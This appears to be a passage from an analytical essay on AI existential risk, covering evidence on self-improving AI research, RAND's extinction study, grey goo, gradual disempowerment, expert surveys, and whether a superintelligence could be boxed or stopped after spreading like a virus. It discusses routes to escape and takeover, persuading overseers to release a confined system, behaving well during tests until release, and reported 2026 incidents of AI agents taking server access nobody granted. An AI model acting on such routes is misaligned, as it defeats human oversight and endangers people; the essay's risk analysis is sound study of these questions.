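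They also suggest that people might hold growth near the threshold by slowing research whenever growth began to accelerate, much as lockdowns kept the reproduction number of COVID-19 near one. This would require people to notice the acceleration in time and agree to act on it.

### AI researchers at work in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing some of AI companies' own research, so they no longer had to rely only on analogies with image recognition. On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

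The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in OpenAI's report in which the typical OpenAI researcher used almost no paid coding-agent time in February, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 worth a day by late August. He guessed that the sharp rise from late July came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The chart shows that researchers found the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much more they discovered with them.

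Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared choices about what to do next in a research project, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In September, however, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because writing code faster speeds up only one part of research, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

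An independent test found a smaller contribution from AI. METR used a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, the programmers had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that was already highly optimised, and they achieved only small gains.

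Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It can quickly clear the low branches, but a person still has to reach the higher ones. A company that had just bought the robot would see its harvest jump and could mistake this for a lasting increase.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors could increase the risk of people losing control, but AI had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from a process in which each round of improvement reliably makes the next one possible with little human direction. It considers the second still uncertain because current systems struggle with long and complex tasks. It adds that the loop need not involve one program rewriting itself,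 since a company of people, agents and automated tests could produce the same effect.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists and AI researchers asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or computing power. They tried to measure whether an improvement in AI, once used in AI research, would lead to a further improvement that was larger or smaller than the first.

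They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive, that gain adds about 1% to research effort. Since algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, they assume that 1% more effort eventually produces another 1% improvement in algorithms. So 15% per point is the threshold at which the loop sustains itself.

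One estimate of how close companies were to self-sustaining acceleration uses two Claude models released more than a year apart, whose scores differ by 16 points. If AI had no effect on engineers' productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A 1% improvement would then lead to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, and the acceleration would die out. The 0.6% figure is probably too high, because the fourfold increase came from the staff survey at Anthropic and covers only the human part of research.

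The result depends heavily on rough numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If the higher figure is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI said the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the authors assumed, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold rises. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the value of each point has been increasing.

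METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the estimate very loose and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The calculation is therefore moderate evidence that no runaway had begun by September 2026, and weak evidence about the next few years.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a hundred times cheaper would cut the total cost by slightly less than half. Some steps also have a natural ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Progress would come in spurts, pausing until AI learned to improve whatever was holding it back. Higher revenue could also restart the process by paying for more chips, but only as fast as investment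 and construction allowed.

Forecasters disagree about how likely a strong acceleration is. In a small study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, because an AI could build its successor even if each generation were harder to improve than the last.

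Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be strongest in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking is often easy to check too, because an attack either gains access or fails. An AI's hacking ability might therefore grow much faster than its ability to run laboratories or factories, and people could face an AI with superhuman hacking ability some years before a superintelligence.

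## From an uncaring system to mass harm

An AI with superhuman hacking ability could steal a great deal of money and shut down computers around the world, but most people would survive that. The third premise, that an indifferent superintelligence's actions would be incompatible with human safety, is a much stronger claim. Instrumental convergence gives such a system reasons to seek resources and prevent interference, but it doesn't establish what would kill people or how many would die.

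### How an indifferent system could hurt people

Some harm would be a side effect, like the disruption the Slammer worm caused just by clogging networks. An indifferent superintelligence might poison a city's water because treating the waste from its own factories would slow production.

A system might also harm people to achieve some other goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it kills the roboticist who would unplug it. Anyone who could switch off a superintelligence or build a rival to it would face a similar danger.

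Finally, a system could displace people by taking what they depend on, such as farmland, electricity or paid work. People could also lose their say in political decisions, and with it the means to protect everything else. In Moravec's forecast, people can no longer afford to live, even though nobody attacks them.

An indifferent superintelligence seems more likely to cause extinction by expanding than by killing its opponents. A system that kills only to prevent interference has a reason to stop once the survivors can't interfere. Hunting down the last villagers in a remote valley would take effort and gain it nothing. But a system that needs ever more land and energy would eventually reach the valley too.

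*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" to mean an existential catastrophe, human extinction or a permanent loss of power. The differences matter when weighing the evidence. Disruption may cost billions of dollars and kill some people, but society recovers. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill more than 800 million people and still leave over seven billion alive. Mass death could therefore be easier to cause than extinction, and evidence that extinction would be difficult doesn't rule it out.

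### When networks and power fail

The NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017 and is a useful benchmark for attacks on computer networks. It wiped machines at companies around the world, and the shipping firm Maersk had to rebuild much of its network. Yet the damage was overwhelmingly financial. A hundred such attacks at once would cost about $1 trillion, roughly 1% of annual world output.

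A long power failure would be far deadlier. Without electricity, cities lose clean water, hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, and food stops reaching shops. A blackout that lasted months across a continent could kill a very large number of people. To cause one, an AI would have to break into the control systems and then keep the power off while engineers repaired equipment and ran what they could by hand.

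The AI would also need electricity. If the grid failed, a system spread across household devices would shut down when they lost power, and one in a data centre would run only as long as its backup supply lasted. Until the AI had its own power stations and a way to maintain them, it would have a strong reason to keep the grid running.

Smaller disasters require much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of forecasters considered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. An event that did ten times as much damage as NotPetya would meet the financial threshold even if it killed no one.

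### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by looking for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

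They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them another way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could not determine whether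 this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Disease would leave computers and power stations undamaged, an advantage over nuclear war for an AI that needs them. But it would also kill the people who run them, and RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on today to shut down once enough people had died.

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic people make each year. Vermeer and colleagues called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would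 be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control.

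An indifferent system has no wish to kill anyone, but it might still meet the first of RAND's conditions by adopting extinction as a means to its real goal. It might also change the climate as a side effect of its industry. RAND argued that nobody could release enough greenhouse gas by accident, partly because the producer would have to hide its work from people who would stop it. But a system that people could no longer stop would not need to hide its work.

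The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, raises a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

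However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. The example shows that a conquest may require few deaths, but it doesn't explain how an AI would get the equivalent of an army. It might hire or deceive people, or take over machines. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that, once robots are common, a single software update could make millions of them serve a hostile AI. The extinction study is good evidence that killing everyone quickly with known weapons would be very hard, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that had already taken control and could wait.

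### Grey goo and waste heat

Physical expansion could kill people without any weapon. In the most extreme version, known as "grey goo", microscopic robots would consume living things to make copies of themselves until nothing was left. The engineer Eric Drexler warned about this in the 1980s, though no such robot exists.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast the robots could spread. Living things would supply the carbon to build them and the energy to run them. If a robot copied itself every 100 seconds, and neither heat nor distance slowed the process, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. Robots carried by the wind from a single starting point would take about a month to spread, but releasing them in many places would shorten that.

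Heat imposes a stricter limit. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as robots releases energy, about half of it in the last doubling, when the robots convert the remaining half of the biosphere. The Earth can lose the extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space:

shortest time for the last doubling = heat released / (heat radiated at temperature T − heat received from the Sun)

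Both heat flows in the brackets are amounts per second. The answer depends on how much energy the robots waste for each kilogram they build:

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling if robots waste 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling if they waste 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 19°C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 92°C, enough to boil water | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

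Freitas thought that 100 megajoules was realistic and that 4°C was close to the warming people would detect immediately. On those assumptions, the robots would need about 20 months to finish without being detected. They would also fail if they went too slowly, because plants would grow back. He estimated that the robots would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

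The much shorter times in the last column assume a theoretical efficiency that no known design achieves. Peter McCluskey raised a more serious objection, that the robots could cut living things into pieces and leave the work that produces most of the heat for later. Everyone would then be dead long before the planet warmed noticeably. Freitas's limit applies to how fast robots could convert the biosphere, and they may be able to kill what lives in it much faster.

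He also thought grey goo was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because the robots would be so difficult to design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a further safeguard, leaving out something a machine needs to copy itself unaided. Both points are reassuring about human engineers, but a superintelligence might have the skill to build such robots and a reason to skip the safeguard.

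An indifferent system could also do enormous damage with ordinary factories and power stations. By Freitas's formula, 4°C of warming corresponds to about 10,000 terawatts of extra heat, roughly 500 times the power humanity uses now. If industry started at today's level and doubled every year, it would produce that much heat in nine years, provided it ran on nuclear or other fuel instead of sunlight. The formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would add to the warming. People would die as their crops failed and their cities became too hot, even though nothing had targeted them. They would see the danger years ahead, so this could happen only if they had already lost the ability to stop it.

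### Losing influence a little at a time

People might lose that ability without a fight. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, produced the tax revenue and staffed the army, institutions would have much less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can neglect citizens they don't tax.

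Each loss would make the next more likely. Companies run largely by AI would have the money to influence laws, and new laws might let them replace more people with AI. People could still vote, but they might rely on AI for their news and on AI-run agencies to carry out their decisions. All of this could happen without a superintelligence, a secret plan or a system that seeks power.

Norway fits the oil comparison poorly, because it has a lot of oil and treats its citizens well. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that people can protect themselves if they secure their rights and a share of the income before they become unnecessary. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning against waiting to secure those protections. The argument alone doesn't explain why people would die, because a society that no longer needed them might still feed them if whoever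 or whatever held power gave their welfare any weight.

Gradual disempowerment supports the third premise but does not resemble the escape of a virus. People adopt the systems willingly, so there is no outbreak to detect or escaped copy to find. It could also prepare the way for faster harm, because an AI that already ran the power stations and factories would not need to break into them.

### The extinction story and how such stories persuade

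Yudkowsky and Soares combine several of these routes in their book's story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable escapes, gathers human helpers and releases an engineered virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer. People give AI more and more computing power to find treatments, while robots replace the workers who are sick or dead. Once Sable no longer needs people, it develops far more powerful technology and takes over the planet for its own purposes, and the survivors die.

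The plague is harm used as a means, and the final deaths result from displacement. The plot also addresses the obstacle that RAND considered important, since Sable keeps enough people alive to maintain its machines until it no longer needs them.

Reviewers mostly criticized the story's beginning. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2025) objected that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability without properly defending it. If AI improves gradually, people should first see weaker systems try something similar and fail. Scott Alexander, a blogger who agrees with much of the book, thought the new technique that makes Sable so capable overnight seemed like a plot device.

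Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one illustration and expect that a real superintelligence would find a route nobody had thought of. That is a fair answer to complaints about particular details. Having many possible routes also makes it more likely that at least one would work. But the routes share requirements. Nearly all of them depend on the AI keeping its machines running without people, for example, so if it can't do that, listing more routes adds little.

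*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that most warnings about extinction are vague and don't explain step by step how today's systems could become so dangerous. But each detail added to such an explanation gives a sceptic something to reject. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen shows how these arguments usually go. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a deadly virus, then answers one objection after another.

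Nielsen argues that we can't rely on built-in limits to make an AI refuse, because armies and others will want models without them, and people can remove them from existing models. He admits that nobody knows whether the virus is possible, but points out that viruses with each of the dangerous properties already exist. As evidence that someone might want it, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and killed people with nerve gas. He thinks the best objection is that governments and other institutions would respond to smaller problems first, as they have with other technologies, but he answers that they may be too slow if AI improves quickly.

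None of these replies proves that the catastrophe would happen, and Nielsen does not expect them to convince everyone. He thinks informed people disagree because they differ in how much they trust arguments from simple models. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about global warming for the same reason, and settling the matter took decades of better models and measurements. Nielsen criticises writers on AI risk for overconfidence and for treating plausible stories as fact. He also criticises sceptics who look for a small flaw in an argument in order to dismiss all of it.

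He thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on AI that escapes control, because people who find that implausible may stop worrying altogether. A technology that could kill most of humanity would be dangerous whether a machine or a person used it. If he is right, a catastrophe doesn't require the second premise, since a malicious person could take the place of an indifferent machine. But then his cult example is evidence that powerful AI is dangerous in general, not evidence for the scenario in which the machine causes the harm on its own.

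### Whether intelligence brings power

All these routes work only if a sufficiently intelligent system can gain the power to carry them out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that it can. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that intelligence alone provides little of it. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago, but are vastly more powerful because of tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions.

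Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large benefits came about forty years later, after they redesigned their buildings and working methods. AI has to pass through similar stages, and in fields where mistakes kill people, such as medicine, rules and caution slow it further.

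They also argue, in response to the paperclip story, that an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system that followed instructions to absurd and destructive extremes would fail in those jobs, so nobody would give it more responsibility.

Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many people start using AI before their institutions adopt it. Doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots at work almost as soon as they appeared. The argument about promotion also works only against systems that fail openly, because an indifferent system that understood the test would do the small jobs well.

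The events of 2026 also weaken the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor treat power largely as something people grant to machines, but the agents at Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. Still, controlling 41 servers for a few days gives far less power than controlling an army or a food supply, and the agents lost that access once people noticed.

The historical comparison is also less decisive than it looks. Human power did grow through tools and institutions, but people used their intelligence to create them, and a superintelligence could start with what people have already written down. It would still need time to build things and run experiments, so Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against a takeover within days. Their case is weaker against a system that could take years, or one that people had already put in charge of factories and laboratories.

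Later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that an AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within the next few years. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such a system is coming soon and how quickly society would adopt it, rather than what it could do once it was everywhere.

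### What experts say about the odds

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want this because of worries about jobs or war, for instance, while thinking extinction very unlikely.

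In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a survey that repeated a question from 2023 about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question in full. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large figures. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

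The researchers gave these answers in December 2024, well before the break-ins of 2026. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% replied. Staff of the companies building the most advanced systems were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The wording of the questions also made a large difference to the answers. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098.

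The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel more recently, in May and June 2026, and set a more precise threshold. It also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The table gives the median answers of the AI experts:

| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date | 10% |
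| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | 62% |

The superforecasters put the smaller event at 70%, slightly higher than the experts did, while the public put it at 35%. The experts put the larger catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. They therefore thought a serious accident or attack was at least twelve times as likely as mass death over the same period.

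NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a third group, more than 270 experts questioned by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. They gave a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. This estimate is weak evidence about the risk of mass death, because a single very expensive cyberattack would also count.

Individual estimates range from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who came to a public event at Harvard about the danger gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began. Agreement between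 surveys on a figure such as 10% is weak evidence for it, because nobody has a record of similar events to check it against, and AI experts may know little about epidemics or power grids.

None of these surveys has a separate question about an indifferent machine that spreads like a virus. Their questions also cover terrorists who use AI, wars that AI helps to start and, in the AI Impacts survey, a gradual loss of human power in which nobody dies. Anyone who gives 10% for all of these together must give less for the one scenario. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed partly about what would happen after the first serious disasters. Some expected those disasters to lead to protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

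## Whether such a system could be contained

Laws passed after an early disaster would help only if people could still control later AI systems. The fifth premise is that people could neither confine a superintelligence nor stop it once it escaped. Confinement depends on the developer's barriers and the staff who guard them. If the system escaped, stopping it would depend on thousands of network operators who may never have dealt with the developer.

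For an indifferent superintelligence to do harm like an unleashed virus, people would have to fail both to confine it and to stop it after it escaped. Confinement can fail while the later response works. In 2004 the SARS virus infected workers at a laboratory in Beijing and spread to several other people, but health officials stopped the outbreak within weeks.

### Sealing a system that people want to use

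Chalmers considers a very strict form of confinement, in which developers would build the AI inside a virtual world where nothing it did could affect the outside. They would study its behaviour there and release it only if it proved benign. He calls this ideal a "leakproof singularity" and argues that it is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that has no effect on people is of no use to them. They must at least observe it, which lets information out of the virtual world and affects what they do next.

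The observers can also release the system, so a system trying to get out would only have to influence them. It could offer to cure diseases, or to save people who would otherwise die within months. Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence communicating with people could work out which messages would lead them to release it. Refusing to talk to it might not help, because a system that had read human texts could predict how its observers would react to its behaviour. Developers would therefore have to stop information getting in as well as out, and even then the design of the virtual world might contain clues about its makers.

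An AI could leak information without escaping, however. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) mentions a proposal by Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no, so that each answer carries one bit. The small Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's tests has 54 gigabytes of weights. An AI of that size would need 432 billion answers to send out its weights, which would take almost 14,000 years at one answer per second.

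A narrow enough communication channel can prevent an AI from sending itself out, but its answers could still be dangerous to act on. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one plan out of about a million, and that plan might do harm when people carried it out. The AI would still need human help to escape, so its ability to persuade people matters a great deal. Yudkowsky tried to test this with games in which one person played a confined AI and another decided whether to release it. He reported some successes but did not publish the conversations, so the games are weak evidence about people and even weaker evidence about machines.

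Chalmers still recommends confinement for early systems, which would be less able to defeat it. Developers could slow the computer that runs the virtual world, giving themselves more time to think. That would remove the speed advantage of Vinge's imagined prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. They could also run the AI's program outside its virtual world, so it could not examine or improve itself. If the AI seemed safe, they could allow limited communication, and only later give it access to the physical world and its own code.

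Containment would give people time to find open hostility or serious mistakes. It would work less well against an indifferent system that understood it was being tested and behaved well until its release. Developers also have to maintain even the simple barriers properly. In the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents got out through a shared software store and Anthropic's models were online because of a misunderstanding, so none of them had to persuade a guard to let them out.

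### A perfect safety check

Even if developers could confine a superintelligence for as long as they liked, they would still have to decide whether to release it. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make this decision correctly for every possible program.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a second program that takes any program's code, uses the predictor to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. When the second program is given its own code, it stops if predicted to run forever and runs forever if predicted to stop, so the prediction is wrong either way.

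Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect safety checker would solve this impossible problem:

1. Suppose a checker always finishes and correctly determines whether running any given program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T. On its own T is harmless, because it only calculates and has no connection to the outside world.
3. Write a larger program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something known to harm people.
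4. The larger program is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
5. The checker's verdict on the larger program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this works for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

For example, T could test the even numbers above two in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. If the larger program opened the gates of a dam once T stopped, a perfect checker would have to settle that question to decide whether the program was safe.

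Most programs are nothing like this, so the proof needs another assumption to apply to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Predicting whether the machine will do harm is then at least as hard as predicting this for every program.

Even a small program's behavior can be hard to predict in practice. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. The best one with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps. One with six states, found in 2010, takes more than 10^36,534 steps, far too many for any computer to run one by one. A superintelligence would be vastly more complicated than either.

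### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single checker can be right about all programs, but people only need to know about the ones they intend to run. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers have also proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications.

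The busy beavers illustrate this too. In 2021, the behaviour of about 40 five-state machines was still unknown. An online group of mathematicians and programmers settled these cases in 2024, although no general method can exist for machines of every size.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. People can in principle follow any set of instructions with pencil and paper, but they choose which calculations to do, usually for a reason. Developers could likewise design an AI that ran only certain kinds of program. They might start with parts they had proved safe and combine them only in ways they had proved would preserve that safety.

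Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would suit a superintelligence. Existing methods of proof work for narrow jobs such as scheduling trains, but people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their doubt about how useful a provably safe system would be is reasonable, but it isn't part of the mathematical proof.

A checker can also avoid dangerous mistakes by being cautious. The paper defines containment as blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. Without the second requirement, containment is no longer impossible, because a checker could simply reject everything, though it would then be useless. A better checker would approve programs it could prove safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Its value would depend on whether any system capable of the work people wanted could pass.

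The paper's title is therefore misleading. The proof limits people's ability to predict which programs would be safe to release, not their ability to build a strong enough box. It even relies on one kind of containment, treating T as harmless because T is sealed off from the world.

The practical difficulties are more serious than the theoretical one. Nobody knows how to define harm to people precisely enough for a mathematical proof about a system that acts in the real world. Today's models are also very hard to analyse. CSER accepts that the consequences of a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk.

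Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already use billions of programs without a proof that they are safe. They suggest approximate checks could make the chance of error very low, though never zero. Such checks are enough for most software, which isn't built to get past them. But an AI with the goal of being released might search for the rare cases in which the checker is wrong.

### Stopping an outbreak with isolation

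If confinement failed, people would have to find the copies and shut them down. Epidemiologists have studied a similar problem, because without a vaccine or cure, health officials can stop a disease only by separating infected people from everyone else. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) showed that whether isolation works depends on the timing of transmission as well as the amount.

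Suppose officials isolate everyone with symptoms perfectly and immediately. Infected people can then pass on the disease only before they have symptoms, or if they never develop any. If θ (the Greek letter theta) is the share of transmission that would normally happen without symptoms, each case still causes R × θ new ones. The outbreak ends only if this number is below one:

θ < 1/R

If R is 3 and nobody infects anyone after falling ill, the outbreak dies out only if θ, the share of transmission that would normally happen before people fall ill, is below one third. If θ is 20%, each case causes 0.6 new ones on average and the outbreak dies out. If it is 50%, each case causes 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

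Real isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a share e of the transmission that would happen after symptoms appear, the condition becomes:

R × (1 − e + e × θ) < 1

If R is 3 and isolation prevents 90% of transmission after symptoms begin, an outbreak can be contained only if θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, is below about 26%. If isolation is 75% effective, θ must be below 11%. If it is less than two thirds effective, the outbreak grows even if nobody spreads the disease before falling ill.

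This explains much of the difference between SARS and COVID-19. Fraser and colleagues estimated that each SARS case led to two to four others without control measures, but that less than 11% of transmission occurred before symptoms. Patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them. Delays increase θ, because people continue to infect others until they are isolated. In Hong Kong, patients often waited two days or more to enter hospital, but that was still early enough for isolation to work. The epidemic killed about 800 people before it ended.

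COVID-19 gave much less warning. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* estimates that each case infected an average of 2.19 others when spread was uncontrolled, with 53% of infectiousness before symptoms. Even with perfect isolation of the sick, each case would have infected about 1.16 others, slightly more than the 1 below which an outbreak shrinks. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* puts the number infected before symptoms slightly below that threshold, at 0.9. But some people never develop symptoms and can still infect others. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* includes them and finds that more than a quarter of the population would have caught the disease even if everyone with symptoms had isolated immediately.

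| Disease | R without control | Share of transmission without symptoms | Limit for control by perfect isolation (1/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Below 11% | 25% to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0% to 20% | 10% to 25% |
| COVID-19, early in the pandemic | 2.19 | 53% | 46% |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30% to 50% | As low as 5% |

COVID-19 was therefore harder to stop than SARS even though, on these estimates, a typical case did not infect more people. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), Thompson, Bansal and colleagues also consider silent transmission a key reason why SARS disappeared and COVID-19 still circulates. They caution that R and θ are only a rough guide, because the outcome also depends on how quickly each case infects the next, where the outbreak starts and whether people follow the rules.

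### An AI without symptoms

For an AI, θ is the share of copying that happens before defenders find a copy and shut it down. The symptoms that reveal a copy might be a large data transfer, unusual demand for processors or an unexpected bill. Suppose each copy makes a new one every three days and would run for nine days if nobody interfered. Each would then make three copies, so R is 3. To contain the spread, defenders would have to remove copies, on average, before they are three days old.

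None of the models in the 2026 break-ins is known to have spread copies of itself, but the incidents give an idea of how long detection can take. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents two days after they got into its servers. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents, though the model had apparently made no effort to hide. A copy that ran undetected for seven months and copied itself every three days would itself make about 70 copies.

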